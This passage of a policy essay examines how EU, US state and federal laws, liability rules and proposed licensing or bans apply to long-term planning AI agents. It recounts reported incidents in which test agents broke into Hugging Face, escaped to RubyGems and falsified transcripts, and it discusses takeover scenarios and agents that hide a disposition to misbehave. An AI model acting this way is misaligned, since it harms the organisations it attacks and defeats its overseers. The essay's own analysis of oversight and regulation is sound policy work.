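The gap in oversight matters most for long-term planning agents. Article 14 requires that people be able to halt a high-risk system "in a safe state", using a stop button or something similar. An agent that has sent money or deleted a database may have no safe state to return to. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the developer has to make oversight possible, but the Act doesn't clearly oblige the organisation using the system to set up the measures the developer recommends. A stop button also works only if someone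 sees a reason to press it, and an agent that behaves well until it has a chance to misbehave would give them no reason beforehand.

Gardhouse and Oueslati want the AI Office to explain what an adequate plan for preventing loss of control looks like for an agent, and who is responsible when several agents cause harm together. According to *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026), the office had published no guidance specifically on agents as of early 2026.

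The Commission says it doesn't need new safeguards. A spokesperson said in September that the EU had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards, Soares reports. In October, Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, said the Act was enough to deal with the risks from autonomous agents.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents, evaluate models itself, require safeguards, and restrict or recall a model. It can also fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has sent formal requests for information to more than 30 developers, according to ABC Color's *Bruselas recibe un informe de OpenAI tras el uso de una web* (2026). The requests cover security, independent testing and monitoring after release.

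A recall is of little use against an agent that is not on sale. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that a company can also reply that it has fixed the problem or switched to another model. He wants regulators to say which preventive measures they could require, such as cutting off internet access until a company solves a safety problem.

The AI Office may also lack the staff to use its powers well. In late 2025 it had 125 employees across six units. METR has 30 people working on agent evaluations alone. Gardhouse and colleagues put base pay for senior technical staff at the AI Office at $52,000 to $109,000, compared with $126,000 to $175,000 at the UK's AI Security Institute. An office that struggles to hire engineers will find it hard to judge whether a developer's account of what its model optimises for is complete.

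### California

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and to follow it. The law defines this as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incidents it covers include those in which a model evades its developer's control.

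SB 53 covers internal deployment more clearly than the AI Act does. The framework must explain how the company manages catastrophic risk from its own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight. The company must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of this risk, normally every three months. OpenAI's framework covers internal use only "in some cases", where the risk comes from a model circumventing oversight.

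California's SB 53 has no separate rules for training. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* reports that OpenAI asked in August 2026 for an amendment requiring developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for attempts to break into other organisations' systems. Developers can already commit to such monitoring in their frameworks, but SB 53 does not require them to.

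Developers must also publish a transparency report before they release a model, and can face civil penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados*. That maximum is about 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest companies that count as large developers, which take in just over $500 million a year. A company that breaks its own framework also violates the law, so a vague framework is safer for it than a precise one.

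In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) defend the law as a way to gather evidence while nobody knows which detailed rules would work. Companies design their own safety practices, and the state checks their claims. But Singer and colleagues note that California still has to decide how detailed the frameworks must be and how to sort the incident reports it receives. They also think the state needs stronger arrangements for independent evaluation, since it can't verify claims without people able to test them. Winshell (2025) argues in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the law is weaker than it could have been because legislators dropped safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them.

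### New York, Illinois and the auditors

New York's RAISE Act, as amended, closely follows SB 53. Large developers will have to publish a framework, and developers will have to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours of determining that one has occurred, compared with 15 days in California. New York's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

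Illinois's SB 315 builds on the same model and requires independent audits from 2028. The audits matter because under the other two laws a company can decide for itself whether its safeguards work. An audit could also show whether a developer that promised to search its training environments for loopholes did so. But setting a legal deadline for audits will not produce the settled measurement methods that Cotra found missing.

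California's legislature passed two bills on AI auditors in 2026. *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) announced OpenAI's support for both on 9 September, when they were on their way to the governor. SB 813 sets up a process for designating independent organisations as qualified to assess AI risks. AB 1405 requires AI auditors to register and sets rules on their independence and transparency. As Lehane describes them, neither bill obliges a developer to have its training examined.

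### The White House accord

The federal government has relied on promises from companies. On 29 September 2026, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Trump called it morally binding.

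The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to make sure the models don't break into other systems. They also agreed to have an internal team, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board check that these controls work. The accord does not provide for a government-appointed auditor or a common testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor and, in effect, its own testing standard.

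CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the White House and the companies set two deadlines on 3 December. Each company is to hire its outside auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards in place and the board committee is to have met.

The accord covers training more directly than SB 53 does, and its auditors should start work more than a year before those in Illinois. But a company that misses one of the accord's deadlines does not break the law.

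| | During training | In internal deployment | From release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Notice to the AI Office, documentation and risk assessment, at least for models meant for sale | Disputed | Full duties; the AI Office can order a recall |
| California's SB 53 | No separate duty | Framework and regular summaries to the state | Transparency report |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | No separate duty | Framework | Transparency report |
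| White House accord | Promise to monitor | No separate promise | Promise to monitor |

### The Hugging Face attack as a test case

The AI Act's duty to report incidents took effect in August 2025, so it applied when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The AI Office could not yet fine a company for ignoring that duty. The Code of Practice sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, starting when the developer learns that its model was involved.

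OpenAI's technical report dates that discovery to 20 July, and the company announced the attack the next day. According to The Indian Express's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Commission officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had each told them of their incidents before announcing them publicly. OpenAI therefore seems to have informed the Commission in time.

Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that OpenAI was obliged to report the attack but that developers might not have to report future ones. The case for an obligation was stronger because some of the agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on the market. If all of them had been copies of the unreleased prototype, OpenAI would have had a stronger argument that the exemption for research and testing applied.

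Two other incidents show how uncertain the duty to report is. ABC Color reports that between 11 May and 2 July, 3,103 agents that identified themselves as OpenAI systems used a German site for software developers as a message board and made 14,666 edits. OpenAI filed an incident report on this, but not on an incident in May in which its models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. The Commission confirmed to Euractiv that OpenAI had not reported the RubyGems incident. Euractiv's article, *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, notes that the Act is not entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a company has to report it.

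In California, a developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The state said the Hugging Face attack did not meet the threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Most of the law's categories of incident require that somebody was hurt or that a catastrophic risk caused harm, and neither happened in this attack.

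One category, however, requires no injury. It covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such deception, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. The agents' falsified transcripts might have counted, because ExploitGym tested hacking rather than deception. But METR found only small trials of falsification, and the state would have had to show that they made a catastrophe more likely. A regulator worried about long-term planning agents would want to know about such trials even without that proof.

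| Rule | Report goes to | Time limit | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | AI Office | Without undue delay; five days for a serious cyber breach | In force, but fines began on 2 August |
| California's SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force; the state said the attack fell below the threshold |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state | 72 hours | Not yet in force |
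| OpenAI's later proposal | The organisation attacked | Promptly | Not law |

None of the three laws required OpenAI to tell Hugging Face. Lehane now wants developers to be required to notify any organisation whose protected systems their models break into during development or testing. Such a duty would be easier to apply than SB 53's categories, because it would depend on what the model did rather than on what its behaviour implies about a future catastrophe.

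Investigators can use broader laws. Reuters reported on 30 September that the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. ITWeb reported that California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has subpoenaed OpenAI over incidents involving its models. Investigators can subpoena training records that developers don't have to publish, but only after something has gone wrong.

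### Pricing algorithms

Some laws regulate learning programs of any size in particular markets. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, applies to "common pricing algorithms", which are methods that two or more businesses use and that draw on competitors' data to influence prices. The law forbids businesses from using one as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and from coercing others into following the algorithm's recommendations. It also makes lawsuits easier to start, because a plaintiff only has to make an agreement plausible and need not offer facts that tend to rule out independent decisions.

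A plaintiff can prove much of this without knowing the program's reward, by using contracts to show who used the software and technical records to show which data it read. But the collusion in Calvano and colleagues' experiment would probably not violate the law, because the firms had no agreement. Evidence that the programs punished price cuts would help explain the high prices, but it would not prove an agreement.

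The US Justice Department's case against RealPage concerned software that recommends rents to landlords. The department alleged that competing landlords gave RealPage private data, which the software used to push up the rents they all charged. Under a settlement proposed in November 2025, any private data RealPage uses to train its models must be at least 12 months old, and its software may not use competitors' private data when it recommends a rent. RealPage must also redesign features that limited price cuts and accept a monitor.

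The monitor can check these terms from data records and the software's settings. However, the programs in Calvano and colleagues' experiment needed only their rivals' latest prices, which some businesses, such as petrol stations, display publicly. A limit on private data would not have stopped the programs from colluding. Such a limit works best where rivals' current prices are hard to see, as with the rents that tenants actually pay.

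*EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents* (Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz, 2026) argues that European plans for reporting incidents with high-risk AI systems have a similar gap. The draft guidance assumes that one system causes each incident. No single program had malfunctioned in the paper's example, the rise in German petrol prices, so no company would have had a clear duty to report it.

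### Recommender systems

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to regulating a system's objective. All online platforms except the smallest must explain the main criteria they use to recommend content. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess the risks their recommenders create, including risks to children and mental health, and take steps to reduce them. They must offer at least one feed that is not based on profiling and pay for a yearly independent audit. The European Commission can require them to explain how their recommenders work and how they tested them, and can fine them up to 6% of worldwide turnover.

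The Commission can often build a case from a system's effects, which can be measured without knowing the discount factor. In February 2026 it took the preliminary view that TikTok's design was addictive and broke the law, citing infinite scrolling, autoplay, notifications and a highly personalised recommender. It said that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long children used the app at night and how often people opened it.

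This evidence can't show whether the recommender learned to create the habit or served people who already had it. A company that has to reduce the harm needs to know the cause, because if the recommender earns more reward by changing users' tastes, removing infinite scrolling will not remove that incentive. The Commission has the power to demand explanations, so it could ask how far ahead the recommender optimizes and whether the company has tested a shorter horizon.

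China's rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since March 2022, prohibit companies from setting up models that induce users to become addicted or spend excessively. Companies must regularly review their algorithms and let users switch recommendations off. Those whose services can shape public opinion must also file information about their algorithms with the authorities.

An official could enforce the ban by looking only at how people use an app, or could ask the company what it rewards. But the rules do not define how much use counts as addiction, so the official largely decides. The fines are also small, at 10,000 to 100,000 yuan (about $1,400 to $14,000), although the authorities can order a company to suspend updates. The rule is simple to state because it concerns a harm that people can observe. A ban on "models that would resist control" could be worded similarly, but a capable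 agent might show no sign that it would resist until it did.

### Liability

If these rules fail to prevent harm, the victims may be able to sue. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have helped victims get evidence from companies and, in some cases, let courts presume that a company's fault had led to the AI system's harmful output. It announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. Jahangir reports that Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, is among the members who say the recent incidents have exposed gaps in the law.

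The EU's revised Product Liability Directive fills part of the gap. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and it treats software, including AI, as a product. A person injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if it refuses or if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. They must also take account of a product's ability to keep learning after release. Under the directive's preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

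These rules suit reward-trained agents quite well, since a victim would rarely be able to show which reward had led to the behaviour. But only individuals can claim, and only for certain losses, such as injury or damage to private property, so Hugging Face could not have used the directive. A company can also defend itself by proving that it never put the product on the market, as would be the case with an unreleased prototype. Gori told Soares that a manufacturer can argue that it lost control of its product against its will. He asks whether that should be enough for AI, or whether authorities should examine what the company did to prevent it.

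California has limited a similar defence. Under AB 316, in force since January 2026, a company that developed, modified or used an AI system cannot defend itself by arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. The victim must still prove the rest of the case, usually that the company was careless and that this led to the harm. The warnings OpenAI received in May and June would be relevant evidence, as would any record that training had rewarded its agents for exploiting their environment.

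Liability gives developers a reason to look for such problems before a court does, including in models they never release. It is much less useful against the outcome Cohen fears. A company can't pay damages that exceed its assets, and if an agent had taken control of the institutions that enforce judgments, nobody could make the company pay.

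## Should building or releasing the most capable agents need a licence, or be forbidden?

Cohen, Kolt, Bengio, Hadfield and Russell (2024) want governments to step in before anyone builds an agent that could take control, whereas liability applies only after the harm is done. They argue that if people tell an advanced system to maximise its reward and at some point withhold that reward, the system has a strong incentive to take humans out of the loop. Since they don't expect testing to expose this, they would ban developers from building sufficiently capable long-term planning agents (LTPAs) and strictly control the resources needed to build them.

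### How the ban would work

Officials would have to decide what "sufficiently capable" means before the agent exists. Cohen suggested on the Center for AI Policy's podcast that experts start from a list of dangerous capabilities and estimate the resources and kind of training that could produce an agent with them. The law would then forbid long-term planning agents (LTPAs) built with those resources or more.

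Cohen offered training compute as a crude version of this estimate but did not settle on a number. He first mentioned 10 to the "20 something" operations, then said it might be "30 something". A ban with a limit of 10²⁵ could apply to models that companies already sell, while a limit of 10³⁰ would apply to nothing for now, since that much computing would cost about $700 billion at the price Heim and Koessler assumed.

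The limit would also have to change over time, because the intelligence an agent needs to escape depends on the world it is in. Cohen said that people might make escape harder, or might "sleepwalk" into a world where systems barely more intelligent than humans could escape.

He would exempt systems that purely imitate people, since he believes that even very good imitators would not direct their abilities towards radically superhuman activities. The ban would cover both training and running an algorithm, so it would also apply to programs that search for plans.

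### Four systems under the definition

If a legislature copied the definition of a long-term planning agent (LTPA) into law and defined "long" as a day or more, officials would have to determine whether a system produces plans and ranks them by how well they serve a long-term goal.

A chess program produces plans and ranks them by how likely they are to win. A tournament game ends within a day, but a correspondence game can last a year, and a program playing one would be a long-term planning agent (LTPA). It should still be legal, because it can only name moves. But officials who judged capability by compute alone would ban it if its developer had used enough compute to train it.

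The imaginary video app is harder to classify. It picks one video at a time, so its owner could argue that it produces no plans. A statute would have to mention actions as well as plans to cover reinforcement learners like this one. The owner could also adjust the discount factor. With γ = 0.94, the effective horizon is about 17 videos. That is less than a day for someone who watches 20 a day, although 29% of the total weight still falls on later days. For someone who watches 5 a day, the same horizon is more than three days, so the same program would be legal for the first user and illegal for the second.

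The most important case is a language model trained by reinforcement learning on coding tasks that take a person a day. It would meet the definition if the law measured tasks by human working time, but might not if the law used elapsed time, since models work faster than people. The developer could also split each task into short episodes and have a second model reward the coding model for how promising its work looked at the end of each. If the second model had learned from finished tasks, the coding model would still learn to do whatever leads to success at the end of the whole task. If the second model had not learned from outcomes, this would be close to MONA, and the law could reasonably allow it.

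It is also unclear whether such a model is capable enough for the ban to apply. The agents in the ExploitGym test broke into another company, Hugging Face, but it locked them out within two days, and they fell far short of taking over infrastructure.

Suppose a company takes a model that has learned only to predict text. It writes a short program that asks the model for ten plans to make as much money as possible within a year, asks which is most likely to work, and carries out that plan. The model is exempt as an imitator, but combining it with the program makes an LTPA. The ban would then apply to whoever wrote the program, and a customer might write one in an afternoon. Cohen's reason for exempting imitators is also weaker here, because the best of many humanlike plans may be better than any plan a typical person would think of.

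If the program only prompted the model for the next step, nothing would rank the plans, and the definition might not apply even if the agent worked for months. Cohen would expect such an agent to be about as dangerous as a person, though a company could run thousands of copies. This exemption would cover few current products, because developers train most of them partly on reward.

| System | Is it an LTPA, if "long" means a day? | Could it escape control? | Main problem for the ban |
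|---|---|---|---|
| Chess program | Only in slow games | No | A compute limit could forbid it anyway |
| Video recommender | Depends on γ and how much the user watches | Probably not | The owner can adjust γ |
| Language model trained on day-long coding tasks | Yes in human working time, perhaps not by the clock | Unclear | The developer can split up the tasks |
| Text predictor run as an agent | Yes, if the program ranks plans | Depends on the model and the amount of search | Users can build one from an exempt model |

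### False positives

Cohen accepts that the ban would stop some agents that would have been safe. He told the Center for AI Policy that research could show more clearly which agents would take an opportunity to escape, which would let the ban cover fewer safe ones. But he is not optimistic that anyone can separate safe agents from dangerous ones very precisely, and he thinks governments shouldn't wait until someone does.

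The case for a ban depends on how common dangerous agents are. Suppose a ban stops 100 agents, one of which would have taken over. The ban is worthwhile if that takeover would do more than 99 times as much harm as the average safe agent would do good. Human extinction easily meets that condition, but it would probably still meet it if only one agent in a million were dangerous. Governments could use the same reasoning to forbid almost anything. A convincing case for a ban therefore requires a credible estimate of the danger, which nobody has.

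Cohen would relax the ban once researchers could verify that an advanced LTPA was safe. But under the ban they could experiment only on weaker agents, and he doubts that results from those agents would carry over to the first one that recognises that it is being tested. Researchers would therefore have to rely largely on theory, so the ban could last a long time.

### The case for licensing

A ban that ends when someone proves an agent safe is close to a licence with a very high standard of proof. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made an influential case for government powers of this kind. They argued that dangerous capabilities can emerge unexpectedly, that developers struggle to stop people misusing a model after release, and that capabilities spread quickly to others. All three are reasons to check a model before release, and the first is also a reason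 to check it during training.

They recommended safety standards, compulsory registration and reporting, and ways to make companies comply. A regulator could punish breaches afterwards or require a licence in advance. A licence matters most when a mistake cannot be undone, such as when a company publishes a model for anyone to download. On the podcast, Cohen compared releasing a dangerous open model for study to releasing pathogens into the wild.

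OpenAI openly supported licensing powerful models, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, before the US government turned against regulation that might slow AI development. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require developers above a compute threshold to submit their systems for testing by the Department of Energy before release.

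### The American proposals of late 2026

Several stronger proposals followed the Hugging Face attack. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three of them. Of these, only Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a full licensing system, requiring approval before a company releases an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues say this would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

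The SAFE AI Act, from Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Officials could also require companies to set and follow limits on how fast capabilities grow or on what goes into developing frontier models. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three and sets no binding federal safety standards.

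Anthropic has circulated its own draft bill, under which the Department of Commerce could stop a model only by persuading a federal judge, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports*. Representative Pramila Jayapal would instead license AI companies. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that every AI company would need a public charter, renewed every ten years, and could own AI infrastructure or AI systems but not both.

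| Proposal | What triggers review | Stage | Who decides | Standard | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MONITOR Act | Plan to release an advanced model | Release | New Commerce Department regulator, using independent verifiers | Approval before release | Stronger ones stay |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Plan to use or release a frontier model | Internal use and release, with possible limits on development | Commerce Secretary, after government testing | Government safety standards; the secretary can block a model that seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger ones stay |
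| FRONTIER Act (revised) | In the July version, the company's revenue and resources | Development and release in the July version | Commerce Department, using independent verifiers | In the July version, "imminent catastrophic risk" | Stronger ones stay |
| Anthropic's draft | A very large model from a company with high AI revenue or research spending | Release or use | Federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Foreseeable, imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring over 50 people | Overrides some |
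| Jayapal's charter plan | Operating as an AI company; plan to release a high-risk system | Operation and release | Congress for companies worth $1 billion or more, a new authority for the rest | Proof of safety in isolated government facilities | State attorneys general advise the authority |

None of these is law, and they are at different stages. Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the original FRONTIER Act on 23 July. Its stated purpose is federal oversight of both "development and deployment" (U.S. House of Representatives, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that this version would let the commerce secretary suspend a company's AI development.

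That version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as audits and incident reporting, while Trahan's revision would override only weaker state laws. She published a section-by-section summary on 19 November, but a week later there was still no bill text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

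The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline on 19 November and, according to Targeted News Service, a discussion draft on 2 December. Schiff's bill appeared the same week. Jayapal has published a framework rather than a bill, and it does not define "AI company". Anthropic's text is an early, private draft.

None of the five proposals appears to make an agent's reward or horizon a reason for review. They would treat a text predictor and a model trained on week-long tasks alike if both were equally large or capable. A regulator with access to the training records could still consider the difference when deciding whether to approve a model.

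### Would they have covered the Hugging Face attack?

A licence for release would not have covered the unreleased prototype behind most of the attack. A check before internal deployment could also have come too late, because the agents attacked during OpenAI's tests, and an evaluator would want such tests as part of the evidence. To prevent the attack, a regulator would have needed to set conditions for the tests, such as no internet access.

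Hashim and colleagues report that the SAFE AI draft would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Under that rule, Hugging Face might have had a claim whether or not the prototype was ever for sale.

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced two days after OpenAI disclosed the attack, would probably not have covered it. The bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow or shut down a system. But Broadband Breakfast points out that it covers systems offered to others, and incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". It also applies only to systems that took more than $100 million of computing to train and, if the operator offers them to others, earned at least $500 million the year before.

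### Who has to prove what

The same evidence could lead to opposite decisions under these bills. In the earlier worked example, after 1,000 clean results, an agent that recognised 99% of its tests had a 6.3% chance of being disposed to misbehave. A regulator who had to approve its release could reasonably refuse until the developer produced better evidence. Under Anthropic's draft, the developer could release the agent unless the government convinced a judge that the risk was foreseeable and imminent. A 6.3% chance of a hidden disposition would probably not be enough, and an agent waiting for wider access would pose no imminent risk on the day of its release.

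The standard is also high. Baker Botts notes that no recently disclosed incident caused $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, so the government would have to argue largely from tests and forecasts.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that the draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model. A clause that bars every other federal agency from suspending a model supports his view. An Anthropic spokesperson told Reuters that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments". Both claims can be true, because the draft would create one power to block models and remove others.

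Campaign groups want stricter requirements for developers. In a letter to the Senate, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits, more scrutiny of models before internal deployment, and a federal minimum that states can exceed. The SAFE AI draft comes closest to meeting these requests. The revised FRONTIER Act leaves out the binding standards.

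### A ban on superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have proposed a bill that would permanently ban developing or deploying "artificial superintelligence". Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that the bill would also create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry.

According to a summary quoted by WLRN, the ban would cover systems that match or exceed human cognitive performance, and systems able to dominate humans, for example by overthrowing the US government. The second category is close to what Cohen means by a dangerously capable agent. The first is much broader. It applies regardless of a system's goals or planning, so it would forbid a perfect imitator of human experts, which Cohen would exempt. It could also be hard to apply, because current models exceed people at many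 tasks and do worse at others.

Leaving the planning horizon out of the bill makes it harder to evade, since a developer could not escape it by adjusting γ or splitting up tasks. But unlike Cohen's ban, the bill would remain in force even if researchers learned to build such systems safely.

### What can pass

President Trump has suggested that he would not sign a bill setting new rules for AI companies, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Democrats will control the next Congress and, by Lau and colleagues' count, will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member votes, so Democrats would need about 31 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators even if they all voted together.

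Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, thinks a strong standalone law would be hard to pass for this reason. He sees better prospects for narrower measures, such as whistleblower protections, mandatory incident reports and perhaps kill switches. Licensing is more contentious. In early December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core of a final bill or on whether it should override state laws.

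Any bill that has not passed when the current Congress ends in early January will have to be reintroduced. The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary emergency powers almost at once, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. If Faisal's reported doubling time of 3.6 months is right and holds, models could by then complete tasks 32 times as long as they could when the law passed.

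### Incumbents and expertise

Critics of licensing often say that it protects companies that can afford lawyers and testing teams. Supporters of the July FRONTIER Act answered this by limiting its duties to companies with substantial spending on AI research, which would spare smaller developers, according to a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. This helps start-ups until they grow large enough to compete with the leaders, but they would face the full cost of compliance at once when they crossed the limit.

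Large companies can also gain from a weak law, especially one that blocks stronger state rules. Hashim sees Anthropic's business interests in its draft. Jayapal's plan tries to reduce the companies' power by breaking up their holdings, but it would have Congress vote on each large company's right to operate, which would give the companies with the most lobbying money a strong reason to spend it on those votes. Licensing individual models on published criteria would give them less to lobby for.

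The government's ability to judge a licence application is also doubtful. The work would most naturally go to the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISSI, until recently called CAISI. AP's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Its officials have also been asked to report informally to the White House, which could let a president grant or refuse a licence for political reasons.

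The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) concludes that compulsory testing will bind companies only as far as the centre has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. Without them, applications would pile up or pass with little scrutiny. But there are only about five frontier laboratories, so the institute thinks government testing could be faster and more independent than a private industry of assessors built from scratch. A few dozen well-paid specialists might be enough at first, and licence fees could pay for them.

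Cohen's ban would demand less of officials in one respect, because they would have to decide only whether a planned system was an LTPA and whether it used too many resources, not whether it was safe. The four test cases suggest that even these two decisions would often be difficult.

### Lost benefits and foreign rivals

A ban would lose the most in fields such as software, where long-horizon training works best. It would still allow Bengio's predictors, systems that imitate people, and agents with genuinely short horizons. These could do much useful work, but customers now pay for agents that finish long jobs without help. A licence would permit some of those agents, if anyone could show that they were safe.

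Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build advanced AI first. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that AI has great benefits and that he believes it can be built safely.

On the podcast, Cohen said the United States could deal with foreign developers by restricting their access to the necessary resources, or by signing treaties with their governments and verifying compliance. If he is right about the danger, a country would gain nothing by being the first to build an agent that nobody could control. That gives rival governments a reason to sign such treaties, but only if they believe it too. A government that thinks it can control the agent would see another country's ban as an opportunity.

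An American lead over China may also be hard to keep. Wiblin considers it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing the trained parameters of American models. If so, faster American development would also speed up China's, and a licence that required better security could protect the American lead rather than threaten it.

Schiff uses competition as an argument for regulation. He said in October that there was "too much of a collective action problem" for companies to police themselves, according to MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*. A careful company falls behind if its rivals don't take the same precautions. A federal law would solve this problem among American companies, but not between countries.

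### Resilience instead of restriction

Cohen complained on the podcast that academics often dismiss his argument as speculation without finding fault with its premises. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute those premises in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They argue that people will not give an AI system great power until it has proved reliable in less important settings, so people would notice early if an agent misinterpreted its goals or sought power.

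Narayanan and Kapoor object to licences and bans as attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands. As the knowledge spreads and costs fall, governments would need ever stricter controls, and a single leak could defeat them. With only a few developers, one failure could also affect everyone. They prefer *resilience*, making society better able to withstand and recover from harm, whatever system caused it. For example, companies can use AI to find and repair weaknesses in their software before attackers exploit them.

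The Hugging Face attack gives both sides some support. The agents needed working credentials that someone had left where they could find them, and the company's defenders stopped them without knowing the agents' goals. Better defences would also raise the ability an agent needs to escape, as Cohen accepts. But OpenAI went ahead without waiting for proof of reliability, even though its staff had seen models reaching the internet in May. An agent that behaved well in minor settings to gain access to major ones would also pass the trial that Narayanan and Kapoor rely on. Their argument is much stronger for agents that fail openly, as every agent in the known incidents did.

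Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) recommends restricting the use of agents by limiting the setting in which each one works, the tools and resources it can use, and what it has permission to do. For example, an agent that sorts a company's invoices might be able to read the accounts but not make payments, and one that advises the operators of a power station might have no connection to the controls.

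Governments could require limits on agents' access now, because such a rule doesn't depend on knowing a model's goals or how far ahead it plans. It would apply to a text predictor run by a short program as well as to a model trained on long tasks. A law could, for instance, require a permit before anyone lets an agent control critical infrastructure. However, agents may not stay within their limits, as happened with the ExploitGym agents. Customers also pay more for agents with wider access, so companies would keep asking regulators to relax the limits.

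### Calls for a coordinated slowdown

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed a statement called Pacing the Frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately slow automated AI development. In response, the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act, a bill described by the Office of Rep. Whitesides, would direct the federal testing centre to track how far AI systems can develop their successors on their own.

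WLRN reports that Amodei called on 12 September for a slower pace, and that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI agreed with him. Trump dismissed the idea two days later and called the claim that AI would take over the world a "hoax".

On 30 November, Amodei published an outline for legislation that went well beyond the draft bill his company had circulated in October. According to Common Dreams, he wants the law to require companies to assess risks before they train advanced models or deploy them internally, and to let the government block unsafe models. He also suggested that companies might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop a more advanced one. Casar replied that slowing down was not enough and repeated his call for a ban.

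Others want development to stop for now. In December, a group called Irreplaceable began a campaign, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s, to halt all frontier AI development. Its director told AP that a pause would give Congress time to write good laws. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans said that AI was developing too fast, though they would not necessarily support a complete halt.

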